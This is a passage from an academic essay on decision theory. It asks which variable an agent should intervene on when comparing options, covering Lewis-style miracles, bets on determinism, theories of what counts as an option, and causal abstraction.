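Lewis's account therefore differs somewhat from an intervention on the act. An agent who intervenes on her act imagines taking one box while still having the circuitry of a two-boxer. In Lewis's nearest world, the miracle changes the circuitry too, though only at the last moment, and her act follows from her new physical state.

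Kment describes Lewis's nearest worlds as those with the best trade-off between matching the actual past and obeying the actual laws. A later departure from the actual past preserves more of it, but it may take a larger miracle to redirect a hand that is already moving. Lewis allowed that there may be no definite fact about how the last moments before the act would have gone.

This vagueness is harmless if the predictor finished her work yesterday, because any reasonable date for the miracle leaves the prediction unchanged. But suppose she scans the agent's brain half a second before the agent reaches for the boxes, and a machine fills box B at once. If the miracle comes a fifth of a second before the movement, the scan stays the same and the agent should take both boxes. If it comes a full second before, the scan changes with the choice and the agent should take only box B. The phrase "shortly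 before" is too vague to settle which of these timings is correct.

The agent must also settle what varies *after* the miracle. Kment adapts a case from Dorothy Edgington in which someone declines to buy ticket 17 in a random draw, and 17 wins. It seems true that she would have won if she had bought the ticket, so we keep the result of the draw fixed. But if the lottery company had used another machine exactly like the first, 17 might not have come up. We keep a chance event fixed unless the supposed change causally influences it, so we need to know what causes what before we can evaluate the counterfactual.

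Elga raises a more basic difficulty in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. Lewis wanted his account to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round, but Elga argues that it often fails to do this in ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes.

### A bet on the distant past

Arif Ahmed used the small miracle to argue against CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a version in which Suzie is certain of determinism and must raise or lower her hand. With each movement, she accepts a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand now.

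| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Any miracle comes far too late to affect 10 million BC, so Suzie uses the same confidence in P, *p*, for both options. Raising her hand is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and lowering it is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Under CDT, she should raise it, because that is worth $9 more whatever *p* is.

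But if she raises her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses.

A causal theorist can answer that this is Newcomb's problem with the ancient past in place of the predictor. One option is better whatever the past was like, and the agent shouldn't give it up for the sake of good news. Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's judgement about this case and thinks that an informal presentation of it misleads readers. If the bet is on whether the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand, the proposition she bets on implies that she lowers it, so its truth may not be outside her control. The careful version avoids this problem because it refers only to the ancient state of the world and the laws. Schwarz's point may explain why the case persuades some readers so quickly, but Suzie still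 swaps a certain gain for a certain loss.

### A bet on the laws

One could avoid Suzie's loss by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. In the nearest world where she moves her hand differently, history is then slightly different all the way back. Her choice of hand movement therefore varies with P, and she lowers her hand.

Small miracles also give bad advice about the laws themselves. Suppose an agent is confident that a deterministic theory L is true. She must affirm it or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth. Kment shows that, with small miracles, denying L never comes out worse than affirming it:

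1. Suppose that if she affirmed L, she would be right. Then L holds in the nearest worlds where she affirms it.
2. Those worlds share our past. So by L, any world with that past in which L holds is one where she affirms L.
3. The nearest worlds where she *denies* L also share our past. Since she doesn't affirm L there, L must be false in them.
4. So if she denied L, she would be right as well.

Whenever affirming L would be right, denying it would be right too, so the agent can be almost sure of L and still have no reason to affirm it. This is much harder for a causal theorist to accept than Suzie's loss, since Schwarz and many others who take both boxes think the agent plainly should affirm L.

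Keeping the laws fixed also solves this problem, but Kment offers a third bet against that solution. The payoffs are the same as in Suzie's bet, and the new proposition is that the laws, together with the state the world was *actually* in yesterday at noon, make it necessary that she lowers her hand. "Actually" refers to our own past even when she considers worlds with a different past, so if the laws don't vary with her choice, neither does the truth of the proposition. The calculation is the same as before, so she raises her hand and is certain to lose $1. An agent who follows CDT can therefore be offered a bet she will lose whether the theory holds fixed the past or the laws.

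### Why the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed

Schwarz argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that we ought to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed when comparing our options, because we have no causal control over either. The trouble arises because, under determinism, holding both fixed leaves only one option.

The trouble doesn't require certainty about determinism, as Elga proved using the pair of choices described at the start. D is a deterministic theory that the agent thinks more likely than not. H says that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. This table gives her probabilities on the supposition that she takes each option:

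| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are unavoidable. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true without H, she doesn't.

Suppose her probabilities for D and H are the same whichever option she considers. Then her probability for D equals both *a* and *e* (from the D columns), and her probability for H equals both *a* + *b* and *d* (from the H columns). The second row adds up to 1, so *d* + *e* + *f* = 1. Substituting for *d* and *e* gives 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* is at most 1/2. But *a* is her probability for D, which is more than 1/2, so at least one of the two probabilities must vary with the option she considers.

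Elga's main result uses the same table. If the agent bets on the theory by raising her hand, she wins with probability *a*, while betting against it wins with probability *d* + *f*, so she will bet on the theory only if *a* is greater than *d* + *f*. In the second choice, H brings a large prize and keeping her hand down brings a small bonus. She will keep it down however small the bonus only if *d* is at least *a* + *b*. She can't meet both conditions, because the first requires *a* to be greater than *d* and the second rules that out.

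In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Solomon finds a related fault in the calculation of expected utility. The reasoning behind two-boxing gives some probability to combinations of an act and a state that can't occur together, such as raising one's hand when the past and the laws of nature rule it out. Such a combination has no outcome and so no sensible utility, which leaves the act's expected utility undefined.

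### Letting beliefs move with the prizes

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it counts against CDT. Elga's proof assumes that the agent evaluates both decision problems with the same probabilities. Fusco replies that an agent who learns what the prizes are may change her mind about what she will do, and then about what an accurate predictor has foreseen. She can therefore begin both problems with the same beliefs but act on different ones.

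In Fusco's example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. She is 75 per cent confident that she will stay and that an excellent predictor has foreseen this. In the first problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the prediction was that she would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so she leans towards staying. She then becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and stays.

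In the second problem, she receives $20 if the predictor foresaw that she would stay, and $5 if she goes to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so going is worth $5 more whatever she believes. She goes, and on the way becomes confident that she won't receive the $20. She began both problems with the same beliefs, but no single set of final beliefs supports both choices.

Brian Skyrms developed the method of gradual adjustment that Fusco starts from. Fusco prefers a more permissive version. It also allows the agent to take the bus in the first problem, because by the time the agent arrives she will be sure that she chose well. Neither version includes a claim about whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had done otherwise, which Fusco counts as an advantage.

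The reply answers Elga's dilemma but not Suzie's case. Her two bets are worth 11*p* − 1 and 11*p* − 10, so the first is worth $9 more whatever she believes about P. As she raises her hand, she becomes certain that P is false and that she is about to lose a dollar, but CDT still recommends raising it.

### Holding fixed only what the option allows

Kment's own theory starts from the idea that an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. To avoid impossible combinations, she assumes, when evaluating each option, that it is compatible with all those facts. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she assumes that the past and the laws allow it. On that assumption P is false, so she expects to lose $1. When she considers lowering it, she assumes that P is true and expects to win $1. She therefore lowers her hand.

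The resulting theory values each option by a weighted average of its EDT and CDT valuations, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that unaffected facts determine her act. It applies EDT on the assumption that they do and CDT on the assumption that they don't. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, use a related idea to defend CDT. They exclude combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses that the laws rule out.

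Kment's mixture gives plausible advice about Ahmed's bets, but an agent who is certain of determinism gives the causal part no weight and so follows EDT in every problem. She takes one box, which some will welcome, but she also pays the blackmailer. She gives up smoking too, if she can't learn by introspection whether she has the lesion. It seems strange that her decision to pay the blackmailer $1,000 over termites should depend on whether she thinks physics is deterministic.

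Elga mentions that the agent could instead use different suppositions in different problems, holding the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. She would then affirm the theory in the first of Elga's choices and take the small bonus in the second, as most causal theorists want. But she would need a way to determine which problem she was in. If one movement of her hand settled both bets, she would need to hold the laws and the past fixed together, and the table above shows that she can't.

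## Whether what an agent controls fixes the variable

A smoker can't choose her genes, and someone facing Newcomb's boxes can't choose how her parents raised her. If it seems odd for an agent to set such variables when comparing her options, the obvious explanation is that she doesn't control them. Perhaps, then, an agent should set whatever she directly controls. This principle would give us a reason to prefer one point of intervention without first deciding how many boxes to take, but to apply it we need to know what an agent directly controls.

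### Bodily movements

People do most things by doing something else. Someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving her finger. Philosophers who follow Arthur Danto call an act *basic* if the agent doesn't perform it by performing another act, as is normally the case with moving a finger. Donald Davidson held that moving the finger and turning on the light are the same act under two descriptions, and that we never do more than move our bodies. If he was right, causal decision theory seems to intervene on the correct variable. The agent sets her movement, and a causal model gives its effects.

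But even simple movements can fail. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) imagines offering someone $10 to wiggle her left finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle her right one. Her right finger is paralysed and may not recover in time. If her options are the two movements, wiggling the right finger is worth $100, because we calculate an act's value assuming she performs it. But if she has only a 5 per cent chance of recovering in time, trying to wiggle the right finger is worth $5, and she should choose the left.

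The mistake rests on the assumption that agents are certain to succeed in whatever they choose to do, which Pollock calls *action omnipotence*. One way to avoid this assumption is to define the options as trying or deciding to move, rather than as the movement that follows.

### The most detailed things an agent can do at will

David Lewis defined an agent's options as the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, provided that they form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any possible situation. The definition does not mention movements or decisions.

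In *What are our options?*, Schwarz gives a counterexample to Lewis's definition. Suppose that an agent can raise her hand at will and that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. By raising her hand, she makes it true that she raises her hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more detailed than the proposition that she raises her hand, so it fits Lewis's definition better. By the same reasoning, all her options include Caesar's crossing. If she is on a quiz show where raising her hand is a bet that he crossed, she will calculate that she can't lose, even if she has forgotten whether he did.

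In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz describes Bob, who has a button in front of him. The button is a light switch, but Bob isn't sure that it is.

| | The button is a light switch | The button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | 1 | 2 |
| Bob doesn't press it | 3 | 4 |

Bob's options should be the two rows. But he can make cell 1 true by pressing the button and cell 3 true by leaving it alone, and each of these cells is more detailed than a row. Cells 1 and 3 don't form a partition, because they omit the possibility that the button does something else, and Bob can't make cell 2 or cell 4 true. No set of propositions meets Lewis's conditions, so under those conditions Bob has no options.

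Schwarz proposed that an agent must have full control over an option, meaning that she can make true, and can make false, any uncertain proposition that follows from it. This excludes cell 1, since Bob can't make it false that the button is a light switch. The requirement is too strong, although Schwarz later decided that it was too weak. If Bob presses the button, it follows that either he presses it or it is a light switch. He can't make that false either, so the requirement also excludes pressing the button.

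Bob can bring about the same things however we divide up the table. The rows are the right division because he doesn't know which column he is in. So even when there is no predictor, an agent's options depend on what she believes as well as what she controls.

### A hiker at a creek

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, starts from an agent's uncertainty about what she can do. Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. Fording has the highest expected utility, and she is strong enough to do it, but she seriously doubts that she is. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. The calculation in favour of fording assumes that she gets across, so it leaves out what would happen if she tried and failed.

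He concludes that something is an option only if the agent can do it and believes she can. He also requires that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. A second hiker might share all of Jane's beliefs and desires but be too weak to cross. If fording were an option only for Jane, the two might have to do different things, although neither could tell whether she was the one who could cross.

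Hedden argues that only decisions meet all these requirements. Jane's options are to decide to ford the creek, to decide to turn back, and so on. The weaker hiker can make the same decisions, even though she will get a different result. Hedden discusses Michael Bratman's view that an agent can decide to do anything unless she believes her decision would be ineffective. On this view, someone in the toxin puzzle who expects not to drink the toxin can't decide to drink it, so what she controls depends on what she already expects to do.

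Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects that the world can block decisions too. He imagines that he can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would alter his brain if he were about to decide to jump. He buys the lottery tickets, and the angel never has to act. Koon thinks we can still criticise him for not investing, so he had options. But deciding to jump wasn't one of them, because the angel, which is outside his mind, would have prevented it.

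His more general argument is that any agent could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus and won't live long enough to decide anything. If people have only the options they can exercise, the duplicate has none. If mental duplicates also share their options, the original agent has none either. Koon gives up the requirement that duplicates share their options. He then moves options outward again, identifying them with complete combinations of the smallest movements, of a muscle or a mental faculty, that the agent consciously controls. He argues that we may often know better which simple movements we can make than which decisions we can make.

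Koon's argument refutes one reason for treating decisions as options, namely that we can't fail to make them. It doesn't show that movements are the better choice, since the bus in his example would prevent those too. Moving inward from acts to decisions removes some ways of failing, but never reaches anything the agent is certain to control.

### Trying, if one can try

Pollock doubts that decisions are the right thing to evaluate. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, while running might do neither, because by then she would be excited and he would see that it was right. The bad effects of deciding seem irrelevant to him when the question is whether he should run. Hedden counts it as an advantage of his theory that it includes the good and bad effects of the decision itself. The toxin puzzle favours Hedden, since the whole prize depends on what the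 agent intends, and an agent who evaluated only the drinking would leave the prize out.

An agent also can't always try. Pollock imagines showing someone a wooden block, burning it, and then asking her to paint it red. Nothing she could do would count as trying. Her belief that the block is gone prevents her from trying, so she couldn't try even if he had only pretended to burn it.

Pollock therefore keeps ordinary acts as the things we choose between, but changes how we value them:

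Expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

EV is the usual probability-weighted average. Suppose an agent will receive $10 whatever she does. Act A would earn her another $10, but she has only a 50 per cent chance of being able to try it. Act B would earn her another $1, and she is certain to be able to do it. The formula multiplies the chance of being able to try each act by the amount the act would add. This gives 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 for A and 1 × ($11 − $10) = $1 for B, so she should choose A. If she multiplied the total amounts instead, she would get $10 for A and $11 for B, and would wrongly choose B.

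He proves that an agent who uses this formula will rank her acts just as she would by comparing the expected values of *conditional policies*. Under such a policy, she attempts a particular act if she is able to and otherwise does nothing. In the example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 and the policy for B is worth $11. Each conditional policy covers only one act and whether she will be able to attempt it, so it is much smaller than the policies an updateless agent compares, which cover every observation she might make.

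Pollock's solution also has no bearing on whether a prediction varies with the choice. He leaves open what kind of probability goes into the formula, and notes that his problem is separate from the one that led to CDT. An evidential agent and a causal agent could both use conditional policies and still disagree about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

### Options that describe nothing

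Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020) argues that no ordinary proposition can meet every requirement we have for an option. An agent's options should be detailed enough to distinguish every act she can perform. But she should also be able to become certain of an option just by deciding on it, because otherwise the option includes something about the world that her decision doesn't settle.

These demands conflict in an example that Schwarz takes from Richard Jeffrey. A marksman adjusts his aim to suit the wind and his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "I shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish these positions. A proposition that gave the exact angles would, but the marksman doesn't know the angles and won't learn them by deciding to shoot. Treating his options as decisions doesn't help, since he also doesn't know that he is deciding on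 those angles.

Even "I raise my arms" is too strong a description of an option. Schwarz is nearly certain that he could raise his arms, but he can't rule out that he has just become paralysed. If raising them were an option, it would look attractive merely because it implies that he isn't paralysed, and wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms.

Jeffrey suggested that an option is more like a gamble. A robot that wants to go left might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2, and the probabilities might change to 0.5 each if it learns that the floor is slippery. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks how the robot could work out which gambles are available. Its programmers can't build in the probabilities, because the robot must be able to learn when its commands fail.

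Schwarz's own solution is to give the agent a set of virtual options. Each command the robot can send to its motors has a label, such as L\*. The label doesn't describe an electrical signal or a movement, and it logically implies nothing about the outside world. But the robot can assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left given L\*, and revise this figure by choosing L\* and watching what happens. When it selects L\*, it becomes certain of L\*, and a reliable mechanism sends the command. Schwarz proposes that people work similarly, with labels that correspond to *control states*, which their beliefs and desires produce and which cause their acts.

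This account handles the marksman and the arm-raiser well, and it needs no option that the agent is certain to carry out in the world. But it doesn't specify what should vary with an option. A label is logically independent of everything else the agent has beliefs about, but it is not *probabilistically* independent. If it were, she could never learn what it does. Just as a robot can learn that L\* usually goes with moving left, an agent can learn that a label usually goes with a predictor having foreseen one-boxing. Schwarz's account is compatible with conditioning on the label and with supposing it causally. He suggests that it might explain why people think of their choices as interventions that ordinary laws don't govern, but he leaves open whether it justifies thinking of them that way.

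### Intending one act and doing another

An agent who can notice what she is about to do, and then do something else, can condition on her intention and set her act. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl show in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that using both variables can be much better than using either alone.

They imagine a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is drunk. Sober gamblers tend to play machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know that alcohol and the lights affect their choice, but the casino does, and its machines detect both and adjust the odds.

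| Gambler and lights | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, lights off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

An observer finds that the gamblers win 15 per cent of the time on each machine. The law requires a rate of at least 30 per cent, so inspectors intervene on the act by paying gamblers to play a machine picked at random. Machine 1 now pays out with an average probability of (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30 per cent, as does machine 2, and the casino passes.

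A gambler has no reason to prefer one machine on either set of figures. But suppose she notices that she is about to play machine 1. She must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking, and these are equally likely. If she follows her inclination, she wins 15 per cent of the time. If she switches to machine 2, she wins (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 per cent of the time. The percentages are the same if she is about to play machine 2 and considers switching to machine 1, so she should always go against her inclination.

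Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, develop this into a general method. The learning program interrupts an agent just before it acts, records the choice it was about to make as its intention, and then selects the act to carry out. They prove that the best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best policy that ignores it, since a policy can take the intention as an input and disregard it. In simulations of the casino, a standard learning algorithm that only set the act could not find a better machine, while a version that also recorded the intention learned to go against it. (One of their examples gives 15 per cent as the result of setting the machine regardless of inclination, but their own payout table gives 30 per cent.)

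The advantage depends on the agent's ignorance. If the gambler knew that she was sober and had noticed the effect of the lights, she would learn nothing new from her intention. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) suggests that a computer program would not often be in the gambler's position. The program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore what can cause its outputs, so a learner with access to the program is unlikely to be unaware of those causes.

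The method also gives an answer in Newcomb's problem, at least if the predictor has read the agent's intention with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose the agent notices that she intends to take one box. Box B is then very probably full. Taking one box is worth $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. She gains $1,000 by setting her act to two-boxing, whatever she intends.

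But Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent *does*. If she regularly overrides an intention to take one box, a good predictor will foresee this and leave box B empty. The casino's machines respond only to drink and lights, so a gambler can change her mind without changing the odds. Bareinboim and his colleagues recognise that an agent may change its mind several times, but count only the last choice before the interruption as the intention. If the predictor has modelled the whole process, including what the agent does after the interruption, that intention is not the variable the predictor relied on.

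### How far control extends

Requiring that the agent control the variable excludes some candidates. Her decision today will not change her genes, her childhood or a brain state that someone scanned yesterday, which counts against Spohn's suggestion that she can place her decision early. But the requirement allows both her present decision and her present movement, and choosing one or the other as the variable can lead to different advice when something responds directly to the decision, as the scanner does in the toxin puzzle.

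It is harder to say that she controls a whole policy. Hedden holds that rationality applies only to what an agent can decide at a given moment, so a sequence of future acts is never one of her options. She can decide now to follow a policy, but whether she follows it will depend on later decisions. In the transparent-box problem, the policy that mattered was the one she had when the predictor examined her. When she sees a full box, she can decide what to do, but on an ordinary causal understanding she can't change the policy that led to it being full.

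Schwarz's definition of ability helps show why people disagree about whether an agent controls the output of her decision procedure. He says that an agent can do something if some decision available to her *would* bring it about, and that a decision is available if some variation in her beliefs and desires *would* lead to it. Both parts of the definition use counterfactuals. In a footnote, he says we should probably exclude "backtracking" interpretations of these, in which we reason from a supposed event to what must have happened earlier.

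If we allowed backtracking, an agent facing a reliable predictor could make it true that box B is full, because the predictor would have foreseen her decision to take one box. An FDT agent reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, since she counts her output, and everything that subjunctively depends on it, as up to her. A causal theorist replies that no decision brings about a fact of mathematics. Both can accept that agents should set what they control, but each will think that only their own theory has agents do this.

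Schwarz's definition doesn't favour the FDT agent as it stands. The variable she sets is the output of a function *for her actual beliefs*, which are among its inputs. If her beliefs had been different, her procedure might have led to another decision, but that would have been the output for a different input. This shows that she could have decided otherwise, but not that the output for her actual beliefs could have been different in any sense. A defender of FDT therefore needs another account of control, which would have to include the logical counterfactuals that nobody yet knows how to define.

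The causal theorist can't settle the matter by appealing to the ordinary meaning of control either. Schwarz compares a walker at a fork in the path, who can go left or right, with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter and can only go down. The walker's direction depends on what she wants and believes, and the other person's doesn't. But nobody has predicted which path the walker will take, and she has no twin whose reasoning matches hers, so she controls her direction on every interpretation of "would". Examples like this explain what control is, but they don't show whether an agent also controls a prediction or a twin's choice.

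## Whether the rules of causal modelling fix the variable

Thinking about control doesn't settle which variable an agent should set, but causal modellers have their own reasons for accepting some variables and rejecting others. If those reasons ruled out all but one of the act, the physical state, the output and the policy, decision theorists could adopt the remaining variable without first agreeing about how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

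The most basic requirement, as MacDermott and colleagues state it, is that a model specify how to measure and set each variable. Acts, physical states and policies on the physical reading all meet this requirement. Outputs don't yet meet it, because nobody has a method for learning what depends on them. That leaves three candidates. The requirement also doesn't address the possibility that different ways of setting the same variable may have different effects.

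### Setting a sum without setting its parts

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with cholesterol. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. But total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented figures, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other.

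| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The chance of heart disease is 10 per cent if she does it with high HDL and low LDL, but 80 per cent if she does it with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is about 48 per cent, so the treatment could help or harm. Spirtes and Scheines call setting total cholesterol an *ambiguous* manipulation. A randomised trial in which every patient took the same drug wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because it would produce a single figure and wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have produced a different one.

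They then change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. The doctor can now predict how setting the total will affect the risk of heart disease. But HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL, so the effect on that disease still depends on how she sets the total. It may therefore be safe to treat a variable as settable when predicting one effect but not another.

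A policy is like total cholesterol in this respect. It specifies only what the agent does for each observation, and many physical changes would produce the same policy. Imagine a program that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, a programmer could make it take one box by rewriting its reasoning, or by adding a final line that reverses its conclusion. Suppose the predictor examines only the reasoning and is right about its conclusion 99 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is $990,000 if the programmer rewrites the reasoning, but only $10,000 if the programmer adds the final line, because the predictor will almost always leave box B empty. The question "what would I get if my policy were to take one box?" therefore has no single answer here.

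The ambiguity causes no problem if the predictor runs the whole program, including its final line, because she then responds to the policy however it came about. So whether a policy is a suitable variable depends on what the predictor examines.

The agent's physical state is also ambiguous, since "one-boxing circuitry" covers many different circuits. Specifying the state down to the last neuron would remove the ambiguity, but no agent could pick out such a state when deliberating, just as the marksman couldn't pick out the exact angles of his joints. Acts are ambiguous too, because an agent can pick up a box with either hand, but in the three test problems nothing she cares about depends on which hand she uses. The requirement of unambiguous effects therefore never excludes the act in those problems, and it excludes the policy and the state only when someone responds to their finer details.

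### The same facts in different variables

Modellers usually explain an intervention as setting one variable and leaving the others alone. Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that the meaning of this explanation depends on which other variables the model contains.

His example is a pair of particles on a line, at positions 2 and 3. Two other numbers also describe them: C, twice the first position plus the second, and D, the first position plus twice the second. Here C is 7 and D is 8. Either pair of numbers determines the other, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But changing only one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 and leaving D at 8 means moving the particles to 0 and 4.

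The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. A model can pair the act with the prediction or, as in one of the divisions considered earlier, with whether the prediction is correct. If an agent sets her act and leaves the other variable unchanged, the prediction stays fixed in the first model but changes with her act in the second.

A causal theorist will prefer the first model, because an act can't physically affect an earlier prediction. Spirtes considers a similar argument for the particles. They occupy separate regions of space, so a process that changed C and kept D constant would need to coordinate them faster than light. He thinks this argument doesn't work for many variables that interest scientists. A person's IQ and personality, for example, don't occupy separate regions.

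The argument works for an act and a prediction made the day before, but it relies on physics rather than on the rules for drawing graphs. It also doesn't help us choose between an agent's policy and her brain state, which are in the same place at the same time.

### A policy and the brain behind it

An agent's policy can't change unless something physical about her changes too. Philosophers say that the policy *supervenes* on its physical basis. This makes it hard to see how anyone could intervene on the policy itself.

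Michael Baumgartner raised the difficulty as an objection to James Woodward's theory, which explains causation in terms of interventions. On Woodward's original definition, an intervention on X may affect Y only by way of X, and must not be correlated with causes of Y that act by another route. Let X be a policy and Y a prediction. Anything that changes the policy also changes the brain, which affects the prediction through ordinary physical processes, and that route doesn't seem to pass through the policy. So nobody can intervene on the policy, and policies cause nothing. The same argument would apply to beliefs, desires and intentions.

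Woodward replied that the definition should not require us to control for a variable's own physical basis. We hold other causes fixed to find out what would happen if X changed and they didn't. It makes no sense to hold the brain fixed in this way, because a policy cannot change while everything physical about the agent stays the same. An intervention on the policy is also an intervention on whatever realises it. Baumgartner answered that experiments could then never show whether a policy helps cause an outcome or merely accompanies a brain state that is the outcome's only cause.

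This is a serious worry for someone who wants to know whether minds have causal powers, but it matters less to someone making a decision. She wants to know what would follow if she had a different policy, and since the policy and its physical basis always change together, she doesn't need to know which of them causes the outcome.

But Woodward's reply helps only with variables that have more than one possible value. An agent could have had a different policy and a correspondingly different brain. The output of a given function on a given input could not have been different, so there is no possible situation to compare with the actual one. The reply therefore supports setting a policy on the physical reading but not on the logical one. The reply isn't needed for acts, because a twitch or a paralysed arm can separate an act from the state that normally produces it.

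### When a summary is safe to set

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for whether a model with a few large-scale variables yields the same answers about interventions as a more detailed one. The modeller can intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or she can make the matching intervention in the summary model. The summary is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model if both methods always give the same probabilities, and if adding a further intervention in the detailed model never means undoing one in the summary. A summary model that uses total cholesterol fails this test, because two diets with the same effect on the total can have opposite effects on the heart.

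In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) give an example with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A detailed model records each person's vote, while a summary model records only how many votes each group casts for a proposal and which side wins. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both. Setting all 33 votes in a group also has a counterpart in the summary model, because it fixes the group's total, but changing one person's vote does not. Similarly, setting one neuron would not usually amount to setting a policy, but setting enough of them would.

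Some variables that summarise a system can only be set together. Beckers and Halpern imagine a square grid of 10,000 black or white pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers cannot differ by more than 2,500. Changing the pixels can fix both numbers, but it cannot fix one and leave the other free to take any value. An agent's policy and her physical state overlap even more. A graph that lets a modeller set them separately is legitimate only if the policy and the state can fail to match, as they can when a machine malfunctions.

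Beckers and Halpern think the original test is too permissive, partly for a reason directly relevant to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They describe two models, each with variables X₁ and X₂. In one, X₂ copies X₁, and the modeller may set only X₁. In the other, the variables are unconnected, and she may set them only together and to the same value. If she matches "set X₁" in the first model with "set both" in the second, each model counts as a summary of the other, even under a version of the test that must hold for all probabilities.

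Suppose one agent believes that her twin's choice depends on hers, while another believes that the two choices are unconnected but that she sets both at once. They will agree about the result of every option they consider, and both will cooperate. Drawing an arrow from the agent's choice to her twin's therefore has the same effect as letting her set both choices.

Beckers and Halpern rule out such matches by requiring that the translation between states also fix the translation between interventions. If X₁ means the same thing in both models, then setting X₁ in one must correspond to setting only X₁ in the other. An agent who describes the two machines separately therefore can't treat setting her own machine as setting both.

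She could, however, describe the pair with a single variable that has three values: both forgo the extra $1,000, both take it, or they differ. "They differ" is ambiguous, like medium cholesterol, because she might get nothing or $1,001,000. If the only settings allowed are the two in which the twins match, the variable meets Beckers and Halpern's conditions for an abstraction, and an agent who sets it cooperates. But the original model, with a separate variable for each machine, is just as sound. If she can set her own machine alone in that model, she defects.

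These two agents differ in their lists of allowed interventions, which the theory of abstraction takes as given. Beckers and Halpern suggest that the list might contain whatever is "under our control", but philosophers of action failed to settle what that includes. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples would stop being exact if the modeller allowed more interventions, and they offer no criterion for choosing among the transformations that are exact.

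A policy might be a sound variable even if no separate part of the brain is devoted to it, because a summary variable may not need its own cluster of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition of abstraction requires these clusters, and they conjectured that a looser definition would amount to the same thing, apart from some technical exceptions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes abstractions that satisfy the looser definition without such clusters.

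### Causes defined by decisions

Perhaps the list of allowed interventions should come first. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines causation in terms of the decisions someone can make.

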